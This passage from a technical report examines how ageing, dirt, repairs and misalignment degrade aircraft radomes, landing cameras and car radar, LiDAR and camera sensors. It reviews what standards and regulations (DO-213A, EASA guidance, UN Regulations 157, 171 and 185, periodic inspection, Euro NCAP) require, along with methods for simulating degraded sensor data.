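| D | 80% | 64% | 89% |
| E | 70% | 49% | 78% |

Aircraft whose radar predicts wind shear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the runway, need a radome of class C or better. Tripp adds that radar makers have to demonstrate acceptable performance with a radome one class lower, as a safety margin. But three extra coats of paint, or six months of flying, can lower a radome by one class. A radome that barely qualified as class C could therefore use up the whole margin in six months.

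The measurements come from DO-213, a standard published by the US standards body RTCA. The current version, DO-213A, includes tests to show that a radome still works correctly after repair (RTCA, 2018). MVG's *Navigating the challenges of testing commercial aircraft radomes to RTCA-DO-213A standards* says these tests also check whether the radome bends or widens the beam and whether it strengthens the sidelobes, the weaker beams that point in other directions. MVG sells radome test equipment, so it has an interest in strict testing.

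DO-213A also made the measurement itself more demanding. The test antenna must sit where the real one does, and the distance to the signal source must be at least

r = 2D²/λ

where D is the antenna's width and λ the wavelength. For an antenna 0.7 metres wide and a frequency of 9.4 GHz, that is about 31 metres. Earlier versions sometimes allowed a quarter of the distance, where the curvature of the waves causes noticeable errors. The new version still permits hand-held test antennas but explicitly does not recommend them.

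### When does a repair need a test?

Tripp gives size limits that determine which repairs need an electrical test:

| Repair | Electrical test? |
|---|---|
| Within 10 inches (25 cm) of the radome's rear edge | No |
| Reaches the core, over 4 inches (10 cm) across | Yes |
| Deeper than the outer layer but not into the core, over 6 inches (15 cm) | Yes |
| Outer layer only, over 8 inches (20 cm) | Yes |
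| Several small repairs that together reach one of these limits | Yes |
| Several repairs in one area, or a repair that touches an older one | Yes |

Tripp also reads the 1977 circular as requiring a test whenever a repair adds or replaces a layer of skin, but the circular says only that a radome should be tested after major repairs. The FAA cancelled the circular on 26 June 2026 and named no replacement in the cancellation notice. Manufacturers' repair manuals and DO-213A still apply.

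Radome testing involves measurement, but it is less regular than airline maintenance in general. Tripp found that few aircraft manufacturers scheduled inspections with the radome removed, and Helicopter Maintenance Magazine's *Maintaining Radome Safety* reports that manufacturers require no recurring radome inspections. A repair triggers the test, so a radome that slowly loses transmission without visible damage might not be tested for years.

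Even so, most car sensors have no equivalent. The aftermarket bumper that Stowe and colleagues tested lowered a radar's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB. A loss of that size would reduce a class C radome's transmission from 84 to 75 percent, which is below class D, and an airline could no longer use the radome with a wind-shear radar. A body shop can fit the bumper without measuring anything. A car radar may well tolerate the loss, but neither the shop nor the owner can tell without a stated limit.

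### Enhanced vision: clear windows and a straight image

An enhanced flight vision system is the closest thing to an approved landing camera. It uses an infrared camera or other sensor to produce an image through fog or darkness, and a transparent display in front of the pilot overlays that image on the real view. In some operations the pilot can use the image instead of natural vision all the way to touchdown.

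The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Enhanced Vision System, Enhanced Flight Vision System* (2025) describes one acceptable way to get such a system approved. If the aircraft is to fly in icing conditions, the system needs a way to keep ice off the sensor window. Flight tests must check whether water droplets running across the window distract the pilot, and must compare the image with ice protection on and off. Applicants with a new system should expect to fly at least 50 fault-free approaches. The recommended test conditions include rain, snow, fog and haze, but not a pitted or dirty window.

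The guidance limits the alignment error at the centre of the display to 5 milliradians, or 0.29 degrees. At the specified distance of 2,000 feet, the image of the runway can be up to 10 feet (3 metres) from the real one. The FAA makes no allowance for sensor misalignment because it assumes that installers can correct any error electronically during installation. For later years, the applicant has to write maintenance instructions, which may include cleaning, but the guidance sets no interval for checking alignment and no limit for window wear.

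Dead pixels may make up no more than 1 percent of the display area on average, and no cluster may exceed 0.02 percent of it within the minimum field of view. In a picture 20 degrees wide and 15 high, the largest permitted cluster is about a quarter of a degree across. At a height of 200 feet on a normal approach, a cluster that size would hide a patch 3.7 metres wide at the start of the runway.

These limits are based on a pilot viewing the image. The display must let the pilot recognise when the image is significantly misaligned, which the pilot can do by comparing it with the real runway when that is visible behind it. A neural network that receives only the camera image cannot make this comparison.

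### What frosting does to a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few figures on runway detection in degraded images. They trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 synthetic images from the LARD dataset and tested it on 2,212 others showing 79 different runways. They then added blur, frost or noise to the test images at three levels. They counted a result as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or found a runway that wasn't there.

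They also tested a monitor that rejects unusual images before they reach the detector. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and compares each with the training images. Adding its correct and false rejections gives the last column:

| Change to the image | Level | Images with a detection error | Images the monitor rejected |
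|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 19% |
| Out of focus | Small | 25% | 34% |
| | Medium | 42% | 100% |
| | Large | 62% | 100% |
| Frosted | Small | 27% | 20% |
| | Medium | 39% | 19% |
| | Large | 41% | 72% |
| Noise | Small | 32% | nearly 100% |
| | Medium | 60% | 100% |
| | Large | 82% | 100% |

When the picture was clearly out of focus, the monitor rejected every image, so no errors got through. An aircraft with that camera could not use its vision-based landing system, which is safe if the crew has another way to land.

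Frosting is more worrying, and it is probably the closest of the three to a pitted or filmed window. At the medium level, the error rate almost doubled, but the monitor rejected the same share of images as when they were clean. It rejected 16 percent of the images with errors and 22 percent of those without, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. Frosting moves pixels locally, which may leave brightness, saturation and entropy largely unchanged. A second monitor, which examined the detector's internal signals, also caught only 16 percent of the errors.

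The frosting is artificial, and nobody has matched its levels to flight hours or measured haze. Dario and colleagues also assessed each image separately. During a real landing approach, the detector receives hundreds of images of the same runway, which would help it recover from a brief error, but a worn window affects every image.

Even less seems to be known about cameras that look for other aircraft. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 3 pixels wide at 3 kilometres. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, the two aircraft would meet in 25 seconds. A loss of sharpness that doubles the width in pixels needed for detection would cut the warning time to about 12 seconds.

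### How a small pitch error shifts the glide path

Aircraft normally descend towards the runway at an angle of 3 degrees. Suppose the landing software measures how far below the horizontal the touchdown point appears, using the camera's stored angle and the aircraft's pitch from its motion sensors. The estimated height is

h = d tan(α + ε)

where d is the horizontal distance to the touchdown point, α is the true angle and ε is the error in the camera's pitch. If the camera points half a degree higher than its stored angle, the touchdown point appears half a degree too low in the picture. On a true path of 3 degrees, the software calculates 3.5 and concludes that the aircraft is too high. An autopilot that trusts the camera descends until the software shows 3 degrees, and the true angle is then 2.5.

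| Camera points too high by | True path angle | Height 3 nautical miles out | Height 1,163 m out | Height over the start of the runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0° | 291 m | 61 m | 16.0 m |
| 0.1° | 2.9° | 281 m | 59 m | 15.5 m |
| 0.29° (5 milliradians) | 2.7° | 263 m | 55 m | 14.5 m |
| 0.5° | 2.5° | 243 m | 51 m | 13.3 m |
| 1° | 2.0° | 194 m | 41 m | 10.7 m |

An aircraft on the correct path reaches 200 feet, a common height for deciding whether to land, at a distance of 1,163 metres. The runway is assumed to start 1,000 feet before the touchdown point. The aircraft still heads for the right place, but on a flatter path that brings it closer to hills and buildings. The error is largest far out, where the crew is least likely to notice it by eye. A radio altimeter or satellite position would reveal it.

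Another method avoids this error by calculating the camera's position from the runway's known dimensions and its four corners in the picture, which engineers call the Perspective-n-Point problem. Turning the camera moves all four corners consistently, so the software calculates the wrong camera angle but the right position. However, the method is more sensitive to errors within the picture. From 3 kilometres out on a 3-degree path, the far end of a 3-kilometre runway appears only 1.5 degrees above the near end. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of one pixel in that gap changes the estimated height by about 6 metres. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) reports that height estimates from vision were less reliable, and used the aircraft's barometer instead.

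Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, measured the accuracy of such a system at Airbus. The median error was about 70 metres with the true corner positions and about 201 metres, or 5.9 percent of the distance, with corners found by a neural network. They then rotated the pictures to simulate banking and changed the contrast, but did not test lens dirt or a shifted mount. A small calibration drift would be hard to detect against a typical error of 200 metres, since a 1 percent error in focal length adds only about 30 metres at 3 kilometres.

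Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate bounds on the error in an aircraft's estimated position and orientation. These bounds hold with a stated probability even if a fault goes undetected. The idea comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver checks whether its satellites agree with one another. Four corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves a little redundancy for such a check. The check can reveal one badly placed corner but not a turned camera, because the corners in the turned picture still agree with one another.

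The bound can include calibration error. In *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), the researchers calibrated a landing camera before their flights and estimated the remaining error. Their rule is to recalibrate if that error exceeds the required accuracy, and otherwise to include it in the protection level. Someone would have to repeat the measurement as the camera ages, or the bound would be based on an outdated calibration.

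### Do the rules for trained systems name sensor condition?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a trained component's data and training are good enough. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of providing that evidence. Under EASA's guidance, as Dario and colleagues describe it, developers should first specify the operational design domain (the conditions in which the component is meant to work) and then collect training data that represents it. The guidance also supports monitoring the system in use for inputs unlike the training data.

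EASA's 2024 definition of that domain covers operating conditions "including but not limited to environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". Sensor condition is implied but not listed, so an applicant could add a limit on window haze or camera alignment but is not prompted to. Dario and colleagues' domain for runway detection requires clear daylight, a marked runway in full view and an aircraft within a certain range of positions and angles. A frosted window breaks none of these conditions. Their monitor for the domain checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, so it could not have detected the frosting.

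The radome classes suggest how a developer could specify the allowed degradation. If a landing camera's domain allowed up to 2 percent haze and 0.1 degrees of misalignment, the dataset would have to include images up to both limits, and a mechanic could check the camera against them.

The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are jointly writing a more detailed standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December, and scheduled the supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027. The standard's requirements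 for datasets and in-service monitoring could therefore still change, and a manufacturer designing a landing camera cannot yet certify it against a published version.

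## What do road-vehicle rules require over a vehicle's life?

UN rules for cars, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), mention worn, blocked and misaligned sensors, unlike EASA's definition of operating conditions. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply these rules through type approval, in which an authority examines a representative vehicle before the manufacturer may sell the type. That vehicle normally has new sensors. The manufacturer's duties to the owner of a ten-year-old car depend partly on whether the car assists a driver or drives itself.

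### Regulation 157: range after years of wear

The most explicit duty is in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. Such a system drives in place of the driver at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, until it hands control back. The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing do not reduce the sensors' performance below set minimums over the system's lifetime. These are some of the minimums for the forward view:

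| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

The regulation bases the ranges above 60 km/h on braking at 5 metres per second squared. They are close to

d = v²/2a + 0.5v

which is the braking distance plus half a second of travel. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), this gives 130 + 18 = 148 metres.

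Suppose a LiDAR detects a car at 180 metres when new. If either its laser loses 20 percent of its power or its window transmits 10 percent less light, the range is still above 160 metres, enough for 130 km/h. With both losses, the range falls to 145 metres, enough for only about 127 km/h. Evidence about the laser alone would therefore not show that the range is still enough for 130 km/h. The system must also lower its maximum speed when its actual detection range falls, but it can do so only if it measures that range correctly.

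The wear requirement does not specify a test, a number of years or a number of sensors. "Lifetime" means the period in which the function is available on the vehicle, so a manufacturer could apparently comply by withdrawing the function from old cars. The manufacturer can also show part of its safety analysis only to the authority, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evidence of durability is any better than the sparse public data.

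Regulation 157 deals with dirt separately from wear. The system must detect environmental conditions that reduce its detection range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or not activating. The manufacturer must also describe its measures against dust, water and packed ice.

Repairs are harder to cover. The manufacturer must document the material, shape and surface finish around each sensor, along with any critical tolerances on its mounting angle, and notify the authority of changes. A body shop that puts filler and metal mesh in front of a radar changes the same properties, but type approval binds the manufacturer, not the body shop.

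### What a self-check can confirm

An automated lane-keeping system must continuously check its detection range and check for failures, and the driver can activate it only after it passes. Regulation 157 gives an example of a range check, which the system passes if it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started.

A check like this could miss a serious loss of range. Suppose a radar detects cars at 200 metres when new, but at only 120 metres after a bad bumper repair. It would still detect a lorry at 213 metres if the lorry reflects ten times as much power as a car, because radar range depends on the fourth root of the reflected power. If the check accepts any object, the radar can pass by detecting a single lorry, even though its range for cars is too short for driving at 130 km/h. A manufacturer can choose a stricter check.

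The approval authority tests the response to failure by simulating a fault in at least one component. It does not test several failures at once under either Regulation 157 or Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, although an old car may well have both a pitted windscreen and a repaired bumper.

### Regulation 171: blocked and misaligned sensors

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. An active system must detect failures that affect its safe operation, such as sensor blockage or misalignment, then safely end the affected assistance and inform the driver. Other features may continue if they still meet the rules.

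The regulation uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet and "shall aim to" for those that it may not always achieve. A system "shall" detect a failure such as a blocked sensor, but it "shall aim to" detect that the car has reached a system boundary, such as fog too thick for its cameras. If the system cannot detect a declared boundary, the manufacturer has to convince the authority that this does not affect safe operation.

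A pitted windscreen could fall under Regulation 171's duty on failures, its duty on system boundaries, or neither, just as it could fall under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or neither. Like ISO 26262, the regulation defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour, but a camera that recognises cars at 90 metres instead of 110 still does what its designers intended, only less well. The manufacturer could treat low sun as a boundary, but the regulation's guidance on boundaries covers roads, weather, temperature, light and other road users, and does not mention sensor condition.

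Like Regulation 157, Regulation 171 defines detection range as the distance at which a system reliably recognises an object after allowing for deterioration over the vehicle's life. However, its functional and failure requirements do not set minimum ranges or separately require manufacturers to prove the range after wear. Instead, the manufacturer declares limits such as the highest speed at which the system can avoid a stationary car, and the system must succeed in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests.

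Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year. The report includes the distance driven, crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, and the number of times the system switched itself off because it detected a failure or reached a boundary. The shutdown counts could reveal a radar model that often reports a blockage. Undetected wear would appear only if it contributed to a crash.

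The required figures also don't separate old cars from new ones. If 10,000 cars in a fleet of 500,000 are more than ten years old and have three times the normal rate of sensor failures, the fleet's average rate rises by only 4 percent. An authority that wanted figures by vehicle age would need the manufacturer to agree to provide them.

| Duty | Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Regulation 171 (driver assistance) |
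|---|---|---|
| Detect | Check continuously for failures and for detection range | Detect failures that affect safe operation, including blockage and misalignment |
| Respond | Slow down, hand control back or prevent activation | End the affected assistance and inform the driver |
| Prove performance after wear | Yes, over the system's lifetime | No separate duty in the functional requirements |
| Monitor in service | Monitor safety incidents and report critical ones | Monitor safety and report at least once a year |

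### Automated driving: from fixed limits to a safety case

The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared validation method. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use UN type approval. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

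Regulation No. 185 will not bind countries that object to it or opt out, according to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July. The Straits Times gives January 2027 as the effective date.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). This may suit ageing sensors, because no single track test can represent every worn windscreen. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes monitoring after deployment as a way to promote safety over the vehicles' lives.

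However, a safety case covers ageing only as well as the manufacturer's argument does. Manufacturers must define the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users among these conditions, but does not mention limits on sensor condition. As with landing cameras, a manufacturer could add such limits for workshops to check.

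The new automated-driving regulation could also exempt some lane-keeping systems from the explicit rule on wear in Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a system from Regulation 157 if it has approval under the new regulation. The safety case and the monitoring programme would then cover sensor wear instead.

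The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. It requires malfunctions to be detected and responded to, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service reporting. As with Regulation 171, a gradual loss of sensor range may not clearly count as a malfunction.

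### Why a fault-code check misses a weak sensor

Periodic inspection is the main time when someone other than the owner examines an old car. EU Directive 2014/45 requires a first inspection within four years of registration and further inspections at least every two years. Inspectors check systems such as electronic stability control partly by looking for a warning light or reading the car's electronic interface. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed extending inspections to more electronic safety systems, including driver assistance, and inspecting cars and vans more than ten years old every year.

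More frequent inspections would shorten the time that a known fault can go unrepaired. They would not necessarily find a weak sensor, because an inspector who reads the stored fault codes learns only what the car has already detected. If 50 of 1,000 cars have a seriously weakened radar and the software has stored a fault in 20 of them, the inspector rejects those 20 and passes the other 30. About 3 percent of the cars that pass would then still have a weak radar.

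Vehicle 1 in the NHTSA-funded tests, for example, took about 15 minutes to display a fault. An inspector who read its codes during that time might have found nothing wrong.

A functional check would measure the sensor's performance directly. For a radar, an inspector could place a metal reflector at a measured distance and compare its echo with the value recorded when the car was new. If the echo were 6 dB weaker, the radar would have about 71 percent of its original range. The test would need open space, careful positioning and access to signal strengths that many radars do not output. It would resemble the transmission test for an aircraft radome, but with the radar still in the car.

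Both UN regulations require the manufacturer to describe how an inspector can check the system's current operational status, and Regulation 157 also covers reading the failure warning through the standard diagnostic port. But "operational" may mean only that the car has not detected a failure. A more useful rule would require the manufacturer to provide a measured range or signal strength, with a limit below which the car fails inspection.

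### Inspection in the United States

US federal law does not require periodic inspection of private cars. States set their own rules, and some require no safety inspection. Federal rules require an annual inspection of commercial trucks and buses, but the checklist does not include driver-assistance sensors. It concentrates on parts such as brakes, steering, tyres and lights.

Federal standards apply mainly to new vehicles. FMVSS No. 127, the emergency-braking standard NHTSA issued in 2024, requires the system to detect malfunctions, including those caused only by a sensor obstruction, and to alert the driver, but it does not require anyone to measure the radar as the vehicle ages. As issued, the standard applies to most new cars from September 2029.

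Federal law also forbids repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. That could eventually cover a bumper repair that blocks an emergency-braking radar. But a body shop that doesn't know its filler weakens the radar signal would probably not be breaking the law.

Maintenance may receive more attention in rules for automated vehicles. A paper that NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October lists a potential chapter on maintenance, fleet operations and continuous safety monitoring, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The outline is not binding. An operator that maintains its own robotaxis is better placed to follow such a chapter than the third owner of a private car.

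### Does Euro NCAP test dirty or worn sensors?

Consumer tests can go further than the law, because manufacturers want high scores. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. These vary the standard test scenarios to make them more like real traffic. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, list them:

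| Layer | What varies |
|---|---|
| Target type and appearance | Kind of vehicle, colour and shape |
| Adverse environmental conditions | Rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity |
| Lighting and clutter | Darkness, glare from the sun or headlamps, signs and stationary pedestrians |
| Driver input before the crash | Natural driving instead of a steering robot |
| Target movement | Speed, acceleration, starting position and direction |

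The list therefore includes dirt but not wear. Proving-ground tests generally verify the layers that concern the car's decisions, while manufacturers often use data from public roads to demonstrate the layers that concern perception. A car could therefore get a good rating for dirt even if no independent laboratory had tested its radar with mud on it.

Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, measured some of the other layers with one production camera and one radar on a saloon car. They calibrated both sensors and found no sign of misalignment. Darkness greatly reduced the camera's detection rate and made its estimates of distance and speed less accurate, but barely affected the radar. They left rain, fog and dirt to future work because these belong to the road-data layers.

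The researchers conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That may well be true for a target that moves slightly faster or at a different angle, but not necessarily for a scratched windscreen, which removes information before the software receives the image. The researchers also expect the layers they did not test to affect perception significantly.

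### Who is responsible for a sensor that nobody knows is weak?

Manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that the driver remains responsible when using driver assistance, and that a car switches off a function when it detects a degraded sensor. Regulation 171 supports the first claim. It assigns control of the vehicle to the driver at all times, because the system only assists with driving. There is also a practical case for holding the driver responsible, since a manufacturer cannot stop an owner from ignoring a chipped windscreen or choosing the cheapest bumper repair.

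But a driver can act on a problem only after noticing it. Anyone can see mud on a windscreen and wipe it off, but few owners could detect metal mesh under paint or a laser that has lost a fifth of its power. If the car doesn't detect the loss either, it leaves everything switched on, and the driver continues to expect help that may not come. The Tesla investigation concerns a similar problem, namely whether the car warns the driver as it should when camera visibility is poor.

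The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges part of this difficulty, warning that the better a system works, the less closely a driver is likely to supervise it. After a system has worked well for eight years, its driver therefore has good reason to trust it, just as its sensors begin to wear.

Recent changes may increase that trust. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed wider capabilities for these systems, which the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called risky (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes further amendments, proposed in April, that would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel, and would add safety-management processes for the period after sale. A paper from the Council of the EU listed Regulation 171 among the rules that the UN forum might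 amend in June.

For automated lane keeping, however, Regulation 157 makes the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's overall safety during the system's lifetime. This fits the design, since the system does the driving and the person behind the wheel may not be watching the road. It also gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to find out how its sensors age.

Switching off a degraded function removes the protection it still provides. Suppose a healthy emergency-braking system would prevent 100 collisions and a degraded one would still prevent 60. If the car switches the system off, the warning has to lead drivers to avoid at least 60 of those 100 collisions themselves for safety to be no worse. A warning light that stays on for months seems unlikely to achieve that. But if the degraded sensor also makes the car brake for objects that aren't there, leaving the system on could be more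 dangerous.

The choice is clearer for a system that steers continuously. Drivers come to rely on it and may react late when it makes a mistake, so it makes sense to end the assistance gradually, with a clear warning. Drivers should never rely on emergency braking, so it may be safer to keep it running at reduced performance and tell the owner that it needs repair.

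## Can degradation be simulated in the datasets used before approval?

A manufacturer can't drive a new model for ten years before applying for approval, so some of its evidence about old sensors has to come from simulation. Researchers can already simulate many kinds of degradation, in some cases quite accurately. They know much less about how much of each kind a car of a given age has, which they also need to know to build a dataset that represents an ageing fleet.

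### Four ways to imitate a degraded sensor

| Method | What it reproduces well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged or dirty plate in front of a real sensor | The sensor's whole response, including exposure control and noise | A clean copy of the same scene; wear inside the sensor |
| Changes to recorded images or point clouds | Many kinds of fault in the same labelled scenes | Effects that begin before the sensor processes its signal |
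| Dirt generated by a neural network | Realistic shapes and textures | Exact control of severity; kinds of dirt absent from the training images |
| A physical model of the sensor in a simulator | Known amounts of blur, noise, lost light or misalignment | Details of real scenes; wear that nobody has measured |

Putting plates in front of sensors, as Stowe and colleagues did, is probably the most realistic of the four methods for simulating damage to a cover, but it is slow. Testing ten materials at three severities would mean driving every route 30 times, with different traffic each time. Kim and colleagues avoided this by photographing a monitor through wet glass, but this wouldn't work for radar or LiDAR, which can't detect a street scene shown on a monitor.

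Changing recorded data takes much less work than making new recordings, because the labels from the clean recording still apply. Misalignment is the easiest fault to simulate. A developer can imitate a LiDAR that has turned by half a degree by changing its stored angle by that amount, without altering the point cloud. A network that works directly from camera images needs rotated images, which are also easy to make, although rotation leaves a strip missing at the edge.

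### What changes to recorded data leave out

*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial faults to nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. It overlays dirt, water, scratches and hazy patches on the camera images. Its scripts remove points from the radar and LiDAR data, and can also add random position errors to the radar points.

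For a wet lens, they first blur the image and then blend in a layer of droplets:

I′ = (1 − α) Ĩ + α O

Here Ĩ is the blurred image, O is the droplet layer and α is its opacity. The three severity levels use opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so 70 percent of the blurred image shows through even at the strongest level. That may be reasonable for condensation, but not for a lump of mud, which is completely opaque.

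The LiDAR script imitates fog or heavy rain by removing a chosen percentage of points at random. This would poorly imitate a dirty window or a weak laser. Suppose a clean LiDAR detects cars up to 200 metres away and receives 200 points from a car at 40 metres and 10 from a car at 180 metres. If dirt cuts the window's transmission to 70 percent, the range falls to 140 metres, so the distant car disappears while the near one keeps most of its points. Removing 30 percent of the points at random would instead leave 140 on the near car and 7 on the distant one. A detector might still find both cars, so the test would not reveal that dirt can hide the distant one.

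Overlays on finished images also leave out the camera's exposure adjustment. Suppose light from a pedestrian's coat of average brightness releases 100 electrons in a pixel, with random noise of about 10. If a pitted windscreen scatters enough sunlight to double the brightness of the whole image, the camera halves its exposure. The coat and the stray light then contribute 50 electrons each, and the noise is still about 10. The coat's signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls from 10 to 5, whereas an overlay that only brightens the recorded image leaves it at 10.

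Kumar and colleagues checked that their files kept the right format, that the effects looked natural and that stronger settings changed the data more. They also tested the altered data on three perception tasks. The format and severity checks show that the simulated faults are consistent, but a comparison with a sensor that is actually dirty would be needed to show that they are realistic.

### Dirt from a neural network

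A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce pictures and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, used this method at Valeo because real soiling is awkward to record. Their drivers had to apply dirt to the lens, drive for a while and start again, and they never got a clean version of the same picture to compare.

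Their basic method has three steps. A GAN turns a clean image I into a dirty one, Iₛ. Because it also alters parts of the picture that should stay clean, a second network then finds the dirty areas and produces a mask m, which is 0 where the picture is clean and 1 where dirt covers it completely. Finally, the software copies only the dirt into the original picture:

Î = (1 − m) I + m Iₛ

The mask also serves as a label, so nobody has to outline the dirt by hand. This version was not expected to work well for water, which bends the light from the scene behind it. An improved version, DirtyGAN, first generates the shape of the dirt and then changes only the area inside it. It makes new shapes by compressing two real patterns into short lists of numbers and mixing the lists. The results are varied, but they lie between patterns already photographed, so a network trained on mud and water will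 not generate a pitted windscreen.

Uřičář and colleagues also compared training on real and generated dirt. The task was to find the dirt, and all the test images were real:

| Training images | Accuracy on real dirt |
|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |
| Generated only | Markedly lower |

Adding the generated images removed about two-thirds of the errors. Enlarging the real set to the same size with flipped and contrast-adjusted copies helped much less, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the improvement. There was no comparison with 16,000 different real images, which would have shown how close generated dirt comes to real dirt. The result therefore supports using generated dirt to supplement real images, but not to replace them. The network's task was also to find dirt, and a network that finds pedestrians through dirt might benefit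 less.

Newer image generators use diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a driving simulator and a GAN. The simulator replays the same traffic in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and the diffusion model makes the pictures look more like photographs and adds snow, which the simulator lacks. The same method could probably produce matched pictures for clean and dirty lenses. But a diffusion model that repaints a whole picture might also remove a distant pedestrian while the label remains, and the test would then wrongly record that the detector missed a pedestrian.

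### Lenses and dust in a simulator

In the rough camera model x = τ(k ∗ s) + v + n, a simulator supplies the scene s, and a physical sensor model supplies the other terms. *SOLAS* (2025) points out that car simulators generally lack a realistic lens, and adds one by calculating how the lens spreads each point of light. It then measures the sharpness of the resulting images with the ISO method used for real cameras. Rendered scenes are better suited to this than photographs, which already contain blur from the lens that took them, and that blur is difficult to remove before adding another.

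This approach can produce large datasets. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) started from about 41,000 rendered images of traffic lights and signs, at distances from 10 or 20 metres to over 100. It then simulated different lens openings and added noise at three camera gain levels. An engineer could use the same method to simulate a lens that has moved 20 micrometres out of focus.

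A physical model still needs realistic inputs. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each dust grain on a lens as a soft dark spot of random shape, which is physically sensible. But it sets the number of grains by trial and error, to darken the image noticeably and produce enough faults for statistics. The simulated grains may therefore look realistic even if no camera in service has that many.

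The inputs needed to simulate ageing inside the sensor are even scarcer. Kettelgerdes and colleagues built their LiDAR ageing bench partly because simulation models mostly overlook ageing. The bench tracks the quantities a simulator would need to render an old LiDAR, such as laser power, dead pixels and noise.

### A toolkit with 94 faults

One of the broadest public collections of artificial sensor faults is the software that Possenti and colleagues released with their catalogue. It has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDARs and 26 for radars, in five categories:

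| Category | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | Cracked lens |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | Deposits on a LiDAR window |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | Radar aimed to one side |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | Lower half of a camera image lost |
| Synergistic (several causes at once) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation |

Every fault that can vary in strength has four levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. The software records the fault, its severity and the random numbers used for each frame, so another team can recreate the same data. A crack or deposit stays in the same place, as it would on a real sensor, while a passing disturbance changes from frame to frame.

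The routines imitate the symptoms of degradation by altering finished images, point clouds and radar pictures. They do not simulate how light or radio waves travel through a damaged part. Some use a physical formula to set the strength of the effect. For example, if a fraction f of a radar's antenna elements fails, the signal falls by −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, or 2.5 dB when a quarter of them fail. The researchers chose most of the other settings using their own judgement of what should count as mild or severe.

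For faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, the software can increase the severity from mild to extreme within one recording. At ten frames per second, a 400-frame sequence would compress the laser's whole decline into 40 seconds. This can test whether a monitor reacts at all, but not whether it would detect the same decline over eight years of changing seasons and car washes.

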